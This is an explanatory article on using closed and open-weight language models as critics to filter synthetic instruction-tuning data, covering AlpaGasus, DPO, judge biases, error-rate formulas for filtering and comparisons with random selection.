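# Closed and open models as critics for filtering synthetic instruction data

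## What does a critic do in a synthetic-data pipeline?

Synthetic instruction data consists of pairs of instructions and responses, written wholly or partly by a language model, that developers use to train another language model. Some of what the model writes is wrong, repetitive or irrelevant, so developers often use a model, called a critic, to score, compare or reject the pairs. Many projects that publish their own models have relied on a closed model as critic. A closed model's owner offers it only as a service and keeps its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) private. The alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

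### Instruction tuning and where its data comes from

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next word on a vast body of text, so the resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Instruction tuning corrects this. Developers collect instructions with suitable responses and train the model to reproduce each response when given the instruction, a method called supervised fine-tuning.

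At first, people wrote the data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI hired 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, its instruction-following version of GPT-3. The contractors wrote example answers for a training set of about 13,000 prompts and ranked competing outputs for a set of about 33,000. They preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But such data is expensive, and people who have to invent tasks tend to choose familiar ones.

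In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to generate instruction data from 175 handwritten seed tasks. At each step, they showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six from the seeds and two from its earlier output, and had it continue the list. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and outputs for the new tasks. The pipeline filtered the results with rules rather than a critic. It added a new instruction to the pool only if its textual overlap with every existing instruction was below a set limit. Other rules removed instructions that mentioned images or graphs, outputs that repeated the input, and identical inputs with different outputs. This left 52,445 instructions.

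Rules of this sort cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. One team member checked 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but 58% of the outputs were acceptable and 54% of the examples were sound in every part. Even so, training GPT-3 on this data raised its score on a benchmark of unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, against 40.8 for the comparable version of InstructGPT. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that most faulty examples still had the right format or were partly correct. The errors still hurt performance, since a model trained on the same data after a later InstructGPT had rewritten all the outputs did 10% better in human evaluation. The team also suggested training what is effectively a critic, a model that picks out the better generations.

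*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) made the approach popular. The Stanford team started from the same 175 seeds but had OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a stronger closed model, write everything. The project's datasheet, tatsu-lab's *Alpaca Instruction Following Dataset*, lists 52,002 examples. Generating them cost less than $500, and fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA 7B on them took three hours and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison with text-davinci-003, judged by five of the student authors, Alpaca won 90 times and lost 89. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation. OpenAI's terms forbade distillation for competing products, which was one reason the Stanford team limited Alpaca to academic research.

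### One example, three roles

Suppose a small group wants to train a model to answer everyday questions. It needs a generator, which is a model that writes the training instructions, the responses or both. The generator writes the question "A train leaves at 14:50 and the journey takes 2 hours 35 minutes. When does it arrive?" and two answers. Answer A is one line and gives 17:25. Answer B is a friendly paragraph that explains every step and gives 17:15.

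The critic receives a question, an answer and a short list of criteria, and scores the answer. Suppose the question requires a sum, and answer A gets it right while answer B is longer and more polite but gets it wrong. If the critic does the sum, it scores A high and B low, and the group building the dataset drops B. If it instead scores B high for its length and politeness, B stays in the training set and the new model learns from a wrong sum. An evaluator grades the finished model on questions that were not in the training data, so its mistakes affect the published score rather than the model.

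Either a closed or an open-weight model can fill each of the three roles, which gives eight combinations, not counting roles filled by people or rules. Alpaca had a closed generator, no model as critic, and human evaluators. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) used LLaMA models for both generation and selection. They took passages that people had written on the web, had one fine-tuned LLaMA write an instruction that each passage might answer, and had another score the resulting pairs. For Starling-7B, both closed and open-weight models wrote the responses and the closed GPT-4 ranked them, according to *How to Generate and Use Synthetic Data for Finetuning*, a survey on Eugene Yan's website. Readers therefore learn little from the statement that a project "used GPT-4" unless they also know which role it filled.

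### Scores, comparisons and preference pairs

In pointwise judging, the critic scores one response at a time, and the developer keeps those that reach a set threshold. Li and colleagues, for instance, used a five-point scale and built one training set from instruction-response pairs that scored 4 or more and a stricter one from pairs that scored 5. In pairwise judging, the critic compares two responses to the same instruction and picks the better one or declares a tie.

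*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of language models as judges, describes the drawbacks of both pairwise comparison and single scoring. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Single scores require fewer judgments, but they can miss small differences and tend to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judging model changes. A threshold of 4 chosen for one critic may therefore be too lax or too strict for another, so a fair replacement requires resetting the threshold, for example so that both critics keep the same number of examples.

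Most critics in this literature are general-purpose models working from a prompt. A fine-tuned critic is an open-weight model with further training on examples of judgments. There are also reward models, which output a number instead of a written verdict. As *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judging models, points out, a reward model scores each response separately, and the higher number wins. Its training data, however, usually consists of comparisons. The link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of contests, under which the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their rewards:

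$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 0.6, the predicted chance that A wins is about 80%. Adding ten to both scores leaves that chance unchanged, so comparisons alone do not fix the zero point of the scale, which may differ from one instruction to the next. Such a model is therefore likely to be more reliable for ranking answers to the same instruction than for applying a single threshold across a whole dataset.

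Two responses to one instruction, with one marked as better, form a preference pair. In the train example the pair is A over B. Here the weaker answer does not go in the bin; it becomes part of the lesson. The older way to use such pairs was to fit a reward model to them and then apply reinforcement learning, which pushes the language model towards high rewards while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They began from a known result: for any reward, the model that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty has a simple mathematical form. Turned around, that form expresses the reward of a response through the model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the instruction. The term cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response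 from that of another. What remains is the loss that direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises over all pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}, \qquad s_A = \beta\,[\log p(A) - \log p_0(A)]$$

Here A is the preferred response and B is the other one. Given the instruction, the model in training assigns A the probability p(A), and its starting version assigns A the probability p_0(A). The strength of the penalty is set by β, and s_B has the same form as s_A. The fraction is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with s in place of the reward. Training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other.

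DPO needs a label for which of two responses is better, and in a synthetic pipeline the critic provides it. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO gives a pair more weight the further the current model is from ranking the two responses as labelled. This is sensible when the labels are right, but it can amplify the critic's mistakes. If the critic prefers an answer of 17:15 to the correct 17:25, the wrong label gets more weight when the model already leans towards 17:25.

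### Language models as judges

Zheng and colleagues studied judges used for evaluation, but their methods were soon used to filter data as well. AlpaGasus, for example, applied pointwise scoring to Alpaca's examples. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-part questions, collected answers from six chatbots, and asked GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, which answers were better. They measured agreement, the probability that two judges, one drawn at random from each group being compared, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question.

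Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human judges 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. These figures made the method respectable. With ties included, they fall to 66% and 63%, while the rate expected from guessing falls from 50% to 33%. The 85% figure also covers only 859 of the 1,343 votes. Agreement ranged from 70% for chatbots of similar quality to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, so a critic can score very well on a test with many easy pairs. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how ties were treated and what kinds of pairs were compared.

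The same study documented how judges go wrong. When the researchers swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in only 24%. A simple remedy is to ask twice with the answers swapped and count a win only if both verdicts match, though this doubles the number of calls. Padding a list with reworded copies of its own items fooled GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 91% of the time and GPT-4 9% of the time. On ten maths questions, each tried in both orders, GPT-4 marked wrong answers as correct in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked directly. Having it solve each problem first, then giving it that solution as a reference, cut this to 3. Some judges also seemed to favour their own answers, but there was too little data to be sure.

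These models are long out of date and the percentages say nothing about current ones. The definitions and the precautions have lasted better.

### What "open" covers

Open weights let others run a critic, keep a fixed copy of it and train it further, but not see what went into it. With open data, others can also get the training examples, and an open pipeline adds the code and prompts that produced and filtered them. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires somewhat less in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. It asks developers for the parameters, the complete code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but they need only describe training data that they cannot share. Few releases meet even this standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds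 that none of the sixteen notable open releases it covers supplies the data recipe, although a Swiss public consortium has published the weights, data and training code of its national model.

When a project's filtering script calls a closed model as its critic, outsiders can rerun the filter only while the owner keeps that model available, even if the project publishes the script, its own weights and the surviving examples. It is debatable whether such a script counts as the full specification of filtering that the definition requires.

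*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models' general ability using an index that combines many tests. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first among closed models with 368 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, ranked first among open-weight models with 337. A publicly available closed model had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier, so the gap is about three months.

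### Two questions about replacement

To decide whether an open model can replace a closed critic, researchers can test whether it gives the same verdicts and whether the data it keeps trains an equally good model. To compare verdicts, they run both critics on the same examples and measure how closely the critics agree with each other, or how closely each agrees with people. To compare the data, they run a downstream test. They let each critic select its own examples, train a model on each selection, and use one evaluator to compare the results, keeping the generator, starting model, training method and number of examples fixed. The downstream test takes far more compute because every selection needs its own training run.

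Two critics can agree on most examples and still lead to trained models that perform differently. Suppose an open critic and a closed critic each keep 9,000 of 10,000 examples, including 300 that the other rejects. They agree on 94% of the examples. If the disputed examples all have passable answers, the two trained models may be impossible to tell apart. But if the 300 that only the open critic kept all contain arithmetic errors, the model trained on its selection may be worse at arithmetic.

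## How does a closed model filter an instruction dataset?

In the founding example, *Alpagasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT score all of Alpaca's training examples, discarded more than four fifths of them, and fine-tuned LLaMA on the rest with Alpaca's training script. The resulting model, AlpaGasus, therefore differs from Alpaca only in its training data. GPT-4, acting as evaluator, rated it above the original Alpaca. Many later filters also use a scoring prompt and a cut-off, but add other checks.

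### The prompt and the threshold

ChatGPT received one example at a time, consisting of an instruction, an optional input and a response. The prompt had a blank for the quality to be rated, which the team filled with "accuracy". ChatGPT had to write a score from 0 to 5 on its own line, then an explanation. A language model writes its output in order, so the explanation could not influence the score.

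The selected set is

$$S = \{x \in V : G(x, p) \ge \tau\}$$

Here V is the full dataset of 52,002 examples and x is any one of them. G is the critic, p is the rating prompt, and G(x, p) is the score the critic gives x under that prompt. S contains every example that scores at least the threshold τ. With τ = 4.5, S has 9,229 examples.

Chen and colleagues chose the threshold of 4.5 from the histogram of scores, without checking which scores went with wrong answers. ChatGPT scored in half points, so the filter kept only examples that scored 4.5 or 5. A threshold of 4 would have kept about 39,000, so some 30,000 examples, more than half of the dataset, scored exactly 4.

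Many of those may have been fully accurate. One rated example in the paper, a comparison of commercial and investment banks, received a 4. ChatGPT called it "mostly accurate" but asked for more specific examples and more detail. The accuracy filter therefore also selected for detail to some extent. Lower-scoring examples have more obvious faults, such as a request for a company logo with an empty placeholder as the response, which scored 2. ChatGPT also misread a response. Asked whether a banana is an animal or a vegetable, the generator had written "Animal: No, it's a vegetable", and ChatGPT gave this a 2 for classifying the banana as an animal.

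### How the filtered data performed

The team compared the trained models on 730 instructions from four test sets (Koala, Vicuna, WizardLM and Self-Instruct). GPT-4 scored both models' answers from 1 to 10 twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time. AlpaGasus won an instruction if it scored higher in both orders, or higher in one and equal in the other. One win and one loss counted as a tie. By this measure, AlpaGasus beat Alpaca on all four test sets, at both 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

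Any cut to 9,229 examples might have helped, so this comparison alone cannot show that ChatGPT chose well. The team therefore also trained models on 9,229 examples drawn at random, and AlpaGasus clearly beat them. About 6,000 examples drawn at random from ChatGPT's selection were enough to match Alpaca, but the full selection did best, so a smaller dataset was not better in itself.

Chen and colleagues then varied the threshold, the quality in the prompt and the critic. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model were:

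| Selection | Examples kept | Compared with all 52,002 examples |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, accuracy of 4.5 or more | 9,229 | Better on all four test sets |
| ChatGPT, accuracy of 4 or more | about 39,000 | Better on Koala and WizardLM, no advantage on the other two |
| ChatGPT, helpfulness | about 2,000 | Better on three of four |
| Claude 2 | about 8,000 | Better on three of four |

Claude 2, a closed model from Anthropic, scored only in whole points. It gave about 41,600 examples a 3, 2,300 a 4 and 8,100 a 5, so no threshold could have reproduced a selection of 9,229 examples. Chen and colleagues suggest using a longer scale to get finer scores. Still, the Claude 2 selection clearly beat a random one of the same size, so the method did not depend on ChatGPT.

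GPT-4 comes from the same company as the critic, so the human study is a useful check. Three people compared answers from AlpaGasus and Alpaca, and AlpaGasus had 63 wins, 64 ties and 33 losses. It won about two thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties, which is a moderate preference.

Results on standard benchmarks were more mixed. The score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, rose slightly. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, training on the filtered data gave a lower score than training on the full data. The team repeated the experiment on Dolly, a dataset of 15,000 examples written by people, and kept about 3,000. In that experiment, the MMLU score fell from 36.25 to 35.83 for the smaller model and rose from 46.13 to 46.92 for the larger one. The largest change was on DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, where the larger model's score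 rose from 26.94 to 34.24.

Filtering the data cut the training time for the 7-billion-parameter model from 80 minutes to 14 and the estimated cost from $27.31 to $4.78. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the time fell from 5.5 hours to one hour and the estimated cost from $225.28 to $40.96. These figures cover only training and exclude the 52,002 requests to ChatGPT.

### The side effect on code

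On the WizardLM test set, whose instructions are divided into 29 skills, the smaller AlpaGasus model equalled or beat Alpaca on 22. It showed no advantage on the other seven, which included coding. To find out why, Chen and colleagues searched the training data for examples that mentioned Python, Java, C++ or C#. The filter had kept 85 of these 718 examples and removed 88.16%, compared with 82.25% of the whole dataset.

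If coding examples had been kept at the average rate, about 127 would have survived. The paper attributes the weak coding results to this shortage and recommends keeping the data balanced across skills. That explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it by retraining the model with the missing examples restored, and the slight rise on HumanEval is evidence against it. Still, using one threshold for a whole dataset changes its mix of subjects whenever the critic is harsher on some kinds of example than on others.

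A preference for detail may also explain part of AlpaGasus's success. In a 2024 reply, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues used no critic and trained on the 1,000 examples with the longest responses. With GPT-4 as evaluator, the resulting model won 67.7% of comparisons and lost 15.8% against a model trained on 1,000 examples chosen by AlpaGasus's method. Evaluators can also favour long answers, so this does not prove that training on long examples produces a better model. Still, a new critic should have to beat selection by length as well as random selection.

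### More criteria and more gates

Filters from 2026 still use score thresholds, which vary widely. *FineInstructions* (2026), a project that turns pretraining text into instruction data, uses a small open critic called Flow Judge and keeps pairs that score at least 4 out of 5. On its rubric, a 1 means the answer is irrelevant, and a 5 means it addresses the question without vague or repetitive padding. *DKL* (2026) describes a much stricter rule for cleaning a set of test questions about books. Llama 3.1 70B rates each question and answer from 1 to 10, and the filter keeps only those rated 10. This removed about 71% of the pairs that people had called ill-formed; the rest had received a perfect score. The rule cut one book's questions from 425 to 313 and another's from 2,269 to 1,554.

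An overall score can also let a strength on one criterion make up for a fault on another. Requiring a pass on every criterion prevents this. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), which deals with the permissions that an AI agent should give its helper agents, used GLM-5.2 as the critic. Of its synthetic examples, 2,871 passed every criterion and 1,542 failed at least one. The paper also used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to judge 100 of the examples by the same criteria, and concluded that the choice between the two critics made little difference, though a sample of 100 would not reveal a small difference.

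Every call to a critic uses money or computing time, so it makes sense to apply simple rules first. *LegalOne* (2026), which presents a family of legal models, discards truncated responses, duplicates and text that mixes too much Chinese and English. A model then scores the remaining examples from 1 to 10 on the quality of the legal reasoning and several other points.

Rules can test some data as well as clean it. *RODS* (2026) generates conversations in which a model has to call software tools, then reruns the calls on a fresh virtual machine to see whether they work. Examples that pass this and other automatic tests go to a critic with five criteria, including whether the reference solution does exactly what the user asked and whether the conversation sounds natural. The critic writes its reasons before its verdict, the reverse of the order in AlpaGasus. A rejected example may get one rewrite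 and a second review.

### Checking an answer against its source

ChatGPT had to judge Alpaca's responses from its own knowledge. If the generator works from a document, the critic can check the answer against that document instead. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026) does this for German law. A model writes questions and answers from the text of a statute, and a reviewer that sees only that text discards the bad pairs. This left 23,905 of the original 31,777 pairs.

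*Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the source passage adds to filtering. Generators wrote questions and answers from passages of contracts, biomedical abstracts and Wikipedia, and the pipeline stored each passage with its example. A source check compared the claims in the answer with the passage and required a score of at least 0.8. A quality check rated how well the answer served the instruction, without seeing the passage, and required at least 0.7.

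The two checks caught different faults. In one run, 8.5% of the examples failed only the source check, 36.6% failed only the quality check, and 17.8% failed both. The quality check could not replace the source check. On FaithDial, a benchmark of answers with known faithfulness labels, the source check reached an F1 score of 0.614 with the largest critic, while the quality check reached 0.184. (F1 combines false alarms and missed cases into a single score, where 1 is perfect.) When the source check used a passage found by searching afterwards instead of the stored original, it scored 0.590. With the smallest critic, though, the passage found by searching gave slightly better results than the stored one.

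The team had also planted faults in about a fifth of the examples. For the largest generator, the checks caught about 90% of the answers that contradicted their source but at most 42% of the poor instructions, which can still have answers that are faithful to the source.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues then tried to recover the rejected examples. The largest generator had produced 8,039 examples, of which 6,046 passed the source check and 4,649 also passed the quality check. For those that failed the source check, the pipeline tried again with higher or lower randomness, a stricter prompt, or a new instruction. Of these 1,993 failures, 1,839 then passed the source check, but only 910 of those also passed the quality check. Examples that failed the quality check got one rewrite aimed at their weakest point, which recovered another 1,555. The final total was 7,114, 53% more than filtering alone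 had kept.

The larger yield did not lead to a better model. ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a model's wording matches a reference answer, was 0.573 after training on unfiltered data, 0.576 after plain filtering and 0.559 after filtering with repair. But most of the training sets were the same size, about 3,000 examples, so the experiment could not show how much the extra examples would help. The size of the generator mattered more than any filter. All the models, including the critics, were open-weight Qwen3 models.

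### Feedback from reference answers

A critic can also help before the generator writes anything. *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* (Mehri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started from LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen instruction-response pairs, and used the closed GPT-4o mini for every step. For each pair, the model first described what made the instruction useful, including its subject and the skills it called for, and then described the strengths and weaknesses of the response. It used the comments on the instruction to write ten new instructions on related subjects and ten that required similar skills. It then drafted a response to each new instruction and revised the draft using the comments on the original response, ignoring any that did not apply.

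The resulting dataset has 10,000 pairs and cost less than $20. It required feedback on only 1,000 reference pairs, whereas commenting on every new response as well would have taken 11,000 rounds of feedback. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did at least as well when fine-tuned on this data as on data made with individual feedback on each response. It won 35.9% of comparisons on the benchmark Arena-Hard, against 30.8% with individual feedback. On AlpacaEval 2.0 the figures were 43.96% and 42.92%, a gap smaller than the standard error.

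Mehri and colleagues also tried filtering the finished dataset. GPT-4o mini compared each draft with its revision, and they kept the roughly 5,000 pairs in which it preferred the revision. A model trained on 4,000 of these pairs scored 42.64% on AlpacaEval, slightly below one trained on the full dataset. Filtering data that feedback had already shaped reduced the compute needed for training but did not improve the model.

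### Rebuilding rejected examples, step by step

*Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds new examples from the ones a filter like AlpaGasus would discard. It starts with 300,932 examples from five public datasets, including Alpaca and Dolly, and uses GPT-4o mini as both critic and repairer.

The critic rates each example for rarity, complexity and informativeness, and gives it an overall score from 1 to 10. The pipeline converts that score to a scale from 0 to 5: anything up to 4 becomes 0, scores from 5 to 8 become 1 to 4, and a 9 or 10 becomes 5. After a statistical correction for likely rating errors, examples with 0 to 2 count as low-scoring, which includes those the critic scored 6 out of 10 unless the correction changes their score. GPT-4o mini also removes examples whose meaning depends on their layout, such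 as program code and tables, because rewriting might break them. Rewriting low-scoring examples in this way would therefore not have recovered much of the code that AlpaGasus lost.

This leaves 123,786 low-scoring examples. The pipeline groups those with very similar meanings and picks representatives from each group. It then merges examples, in the simplest case two at a time. For instance, it might turn a vague question about vitamin C and a thin answer about scurvy into one full question about why sailors fell ill. GPT-4o mini decides whether the two sources share a subject, have related subjects or have nothing in common. The pipeline prescribes three ways of combining the material in each case, and the model writes one candidate using each way.

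The candidate then goes through two rounds of checking. In the first, GPT-4o mini checks whether it uses the key terms of both sources, asks a clear question, supplies the necessary context and contains a direct answer. If something is missing, a fixed table of rules selects a repair instruction for that fault, and the model tries again. The second round works the same way but changes only the answer, to make it direct and free of irrelevant material. Each round allows three versions. If none passes, the pipeline keeps the one with the fewest faults, so the checks do not guarantee that the result is sound.

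The process yields 54,888 new examples. Yang and colleagues trained two models on them and on the original data, and averaged the scores on five benchmarks:

| Training data | Examples | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring originals | 123,786 | 45.7 | 51.8 |
| High-scoring originals | 131,247 | 50.3 | 56.0 |
| All originals | 300,932 | 48.7 | 56.8 |
| Rebuilt examples | 54,888 | 52.2 | 57.4 |

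The rebuilt examples clearly beat the low-scoring ones they came from. Their lead over the full dataset is less certain, especially for Llama, where it is 0.6 points and the full-data result had a standard deviation of 1.3 over two runs. The paper also notes that merging changes the mix of subjects, so better quality may not explain the whole gain.

They also checked 30 of the rebuilt examples by hand. The question was clear in 28, but the answer was faithful and consistent in only 18, and 14 met all five criteria. The flawed data still improved the model, as with Self-Instruct.

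## When does filtering help, and how accurate must the critic be?

A critic can err by rejecting good examples or accepting bad ones. How much harm these errors do depends on how much of the data was bad to begin with. A short formula relates the two error rates to the share of bad data, and it accounts for only some of the disagreement between experiments on filtering.

### The share of good examples after filtering

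Suppose that a share p of the examples is good, and that the critic keeps a share t of the good examples and a share f of the bad ones. Out of N examples, the filtered set then has ptN good ones and (1 − p)fN bad ones. Dividing the good ones by the total gives

$$\text{share good after filtering} = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

Take two critics. Critic A keeps 95% of the good examples and 20% of the bad ones (t = 0.95, f = 0.20). Critic B is somewhat worse, with t = 0.90 and f = 0.30. Starting from 10,000 examples, they give these results:

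| Good at the start | Critic | Good examples kept | Bad examples kept | Share good after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | A | 7,600 | 400 | 95.0% |
| 80% | B | 7,200 | 600 | 92.3% |
| 20% | A | 1,900 | 1,600 | 54.3% |
| 20% | B | 1,800 | 2,400 | 42.9% |

The gap between the critics is 2.7 percentage points when most of the data is good and 11.4 points when most of it is bad, so a better critic matters more when most of the data is bad. For A and B, the gap is widest when about 21% of the data is good. It narrows below that because neither critic can produce a good dataset when almost none of the data is good.

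The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the number of good examples for each bad one. Filtering multiplies the odds by t/f, which is 4.75 for A and 3 for B. To get from 80% good (odds of 4) to 95% good (odds of 19), a critic needs a ratio of 4.75, which A has. To reach 95% from data that is only 20% good, it needs a ratio of 76. A critic that keeps 95% of the good examples can therefore let through at most 1.25% of the bad ones.

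Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this ratio. A very strict critic might keep half of the good examples and 5% of the bad ones. On data that is 80% good, it would judge 59% of examples correctly, compared with 92% for A, yet 97.6% of the examples it kept would be good. It would also keep fewer examples, 4,100 compared with A's 8,000. To find out whether a critic is good enough, a project should therefore have people label a sample and measure t and f separately. The sample has to include enough bad examples to estimate f well. With 100 of them, an estimate of f = 0.20 has a standard error of four percentage points.

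### A threshold for imperfect critics

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out mathematically when an imperfect critic is good enough. Model collapse is the decline in performance that can follow when developers train models on the output of other models. In the simplest version of the theory, every example is a point that belongs to one of two classes. A generator labels the points, sometimes wrongly, a critic keeps or discards each labelled point, and a simple classifier learns from what remains. With unlimited data, the classifier becomes perfect if the generator's error rate is below a breakdown point of

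$$e^* = \frac{1}{1 + f/t}$$

Above the breakdown point, the classifier gets everything wrong. Without a filter, t and f are both 1, so the breakdown point is 0.5. With a perfect critic, f is 0 and the breakdown point is 1, so any generator that is sometimes right is good enough.

The breakdown point is 0.826 for critic A and 0.75 for critic B, so on data that is 80% bad, A is good enough and B is not. Filtering works if good examples outnumber bad ones afterward, and here they make up 54.3% of the examples A keeps but only 42.9% of those B keeps. The change from success to failure is abrupt because there are only two labels. Each wrong label pushes the classifier in exactly the opposite direction from a right one, so with unlimited data the classifier follows whichever kind is more common.

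Real training data is finite, and an answer can be wrong in many ways. In simulations with limited data, Feng and colleagues found gradual changes instead of a jump. With one weak critic, the model performed best at about 10,000 examples, and adding more of the data the critic had approved made it worse.

They also tried a task with a wider range of wrong answers. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices, a task whose answers a computer can check. Its answers were within 1% of the correct values for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the candidate it rated most probable was right only 19.2% of the time.

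The team then had this generator answer up to 10 million new problems and trained new models on the results. Without a filter, the new model did worse than the generator, despite having 50 times as much training data. With a perfect critic, accuracy nearly doubled. To simulate imperfect critics, the team kept every right answer and a fixed fraction of the wrong ones. The new model overtook the generator at a breakdown point of about 0.65, where the critic lets through about 54% of the wrong answers.

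By the formula above, only about a third of the kept answers were right at that point, so improvement on this task did not require a majority of correct answers. One likely reason is that many of the "wrong" answers were near misses, since the generator was within 2% on 66.9% of matrices. Beating the generator is also much easier than reaching the perfect accuracy in the theorem.

A third test used a collection of 307,000 news articles with professional summaries. The team fine-tuned the generator, a Llama-2 7B model, on an eighth of the collection, had it summarise all the articles, and compared several ways of selecting the best summaries. An ideal critic, which scored each summary by its overlap with the professional one, worked best. The other two critics kept the summaries with the lowest perplexity, meaning those whose wording a model predicted best. One measured perplexity with a fine-tuned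 Llama-3 model and the other with the generator itself.

Llama-3 wrote better summaries than the generator, but using it to select examples worked about as well as selecting at random. A model trained on examples the generator selected itself outperformed the generator. A version of the breakdown point adapted to graded scores tracked these results. Feng and colleagues explain that a critic's usefulness depends on both its own skill and how its judgments relate to the generator's errors. They also suggest that the generator chose examples that were easy to learn. The models judged examples by perplexity, which is a crude measure, and they might rank differently as critics if prompted to write verdicts.

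### What the formula leaves out

A filter can raise the share of good examples and still leave too few of them. On the data that is 20% good, critic A discards 6,500 of 10,000 examples. Many of these may have been useful, since GPT-3 still learned the right format from flawed outputs in Self-Instruct. An experiment would be needed to show whether the smaller, cleaner set trains a better model.

The formula also ignores which topics the kept examples cover. When 80% of the data is good, critic B keeps 7,200 of the 8,000 good examples. If 1,000 of those 8,000 are about programming, B could reach that total by keeping 97% of the others and only 41% of the programming examples. Its overall t would still be 0.90, but the model would be trained on far less code, much as AlpaGasus was.

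Correlated errors are harder to spot. Suppose a project runs critic A twice over data that is 20% good, and the first pass raises the share of good examples to 54.3%. The second pass would raise it to 85% if its mistakes were independent of the first, but would change nothing if A made the same mistakes again. The bad examples that survive may also share one fault, such as a wrong rule for adding times, and a model can learn a consistent error more easily than a mixture of contradictory errors.

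### Random selection is hard to beat

A random subset of the same size as a filtered one is a good control because it removes as much data but tends to preserve the mix of subjects. AlpaGasus outperformed this control, but other methods often have not. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) replicates several methods that select examples using a model's own signals instead of an outside critic. On two datasets with millions of examples, nearly all of them struggled to beat random selection by a significant margin. Variety mattered more than quality, and selecting by length was a stable way to improve results.

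Whether filtering helps can also depend on how many examples are kept. On Dolly, the human-written dataset from the AlpaGasus experiments, *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2024) found that choosing examples by quality was worse than choosing them at random when 1,000 were kept, but better when 3,000 were kept.

In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) investigated why random selection does so well. They compared it with five scores that pick out difficult examples, such as those to which the model assigns a low probability. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on 1% to 75% of three question-answering datasets. Random selection was consistently competitive and often the best method.

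Their explanation is coverage, or how well the selection represents the full dataset. To measure it, they clustered the examples by the model's internal representations and compared each cluster's share of the selection with its share of the full data. Random selection always matched the full data most closely. The more a selection differed from the full data, the lower the trained model's accuracy tended to be, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship).

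Pandia and colleagues then selected for coverage directly, by grouping the data into as many clusters as they wanted examples and taking one example from each. This did about as well as random selection on the question-answering datasets. They also tested it on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a much broader instruction dataset. With a quarter of that data, the model trained on examples selected for coverage scored 40.2 on the programming test HumanEval, against 37.5 for random selection and 29.5 to 32.3 for the four difficulty scores they tested there. Training on all 50,000 examples gave 45.9. With 5% of the data, however, random selection beat coverage selection by 36.5 to 31.8.

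These results are stronger evidence against choosing examples for difficulty than against removing wrong answers. A difficult example may be correct, so the project cannot use a low score from the model to judge whether to trust the answer. The correlation with coverage also does not establish a cause, as the paper acknowledges. The practical lesson is to compare the mix of subjects before and after a critic filters the data.

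### When answer filters did not help

The most thorough evidence against filtering comes from OpenThoughts, an open project that builds training data for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering. Its paper, *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025), reports more than 1,000 experiments that changed one stage of the data pipeline at a time. Each experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, usually on 31,600 examples, and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks in code, maths and science.

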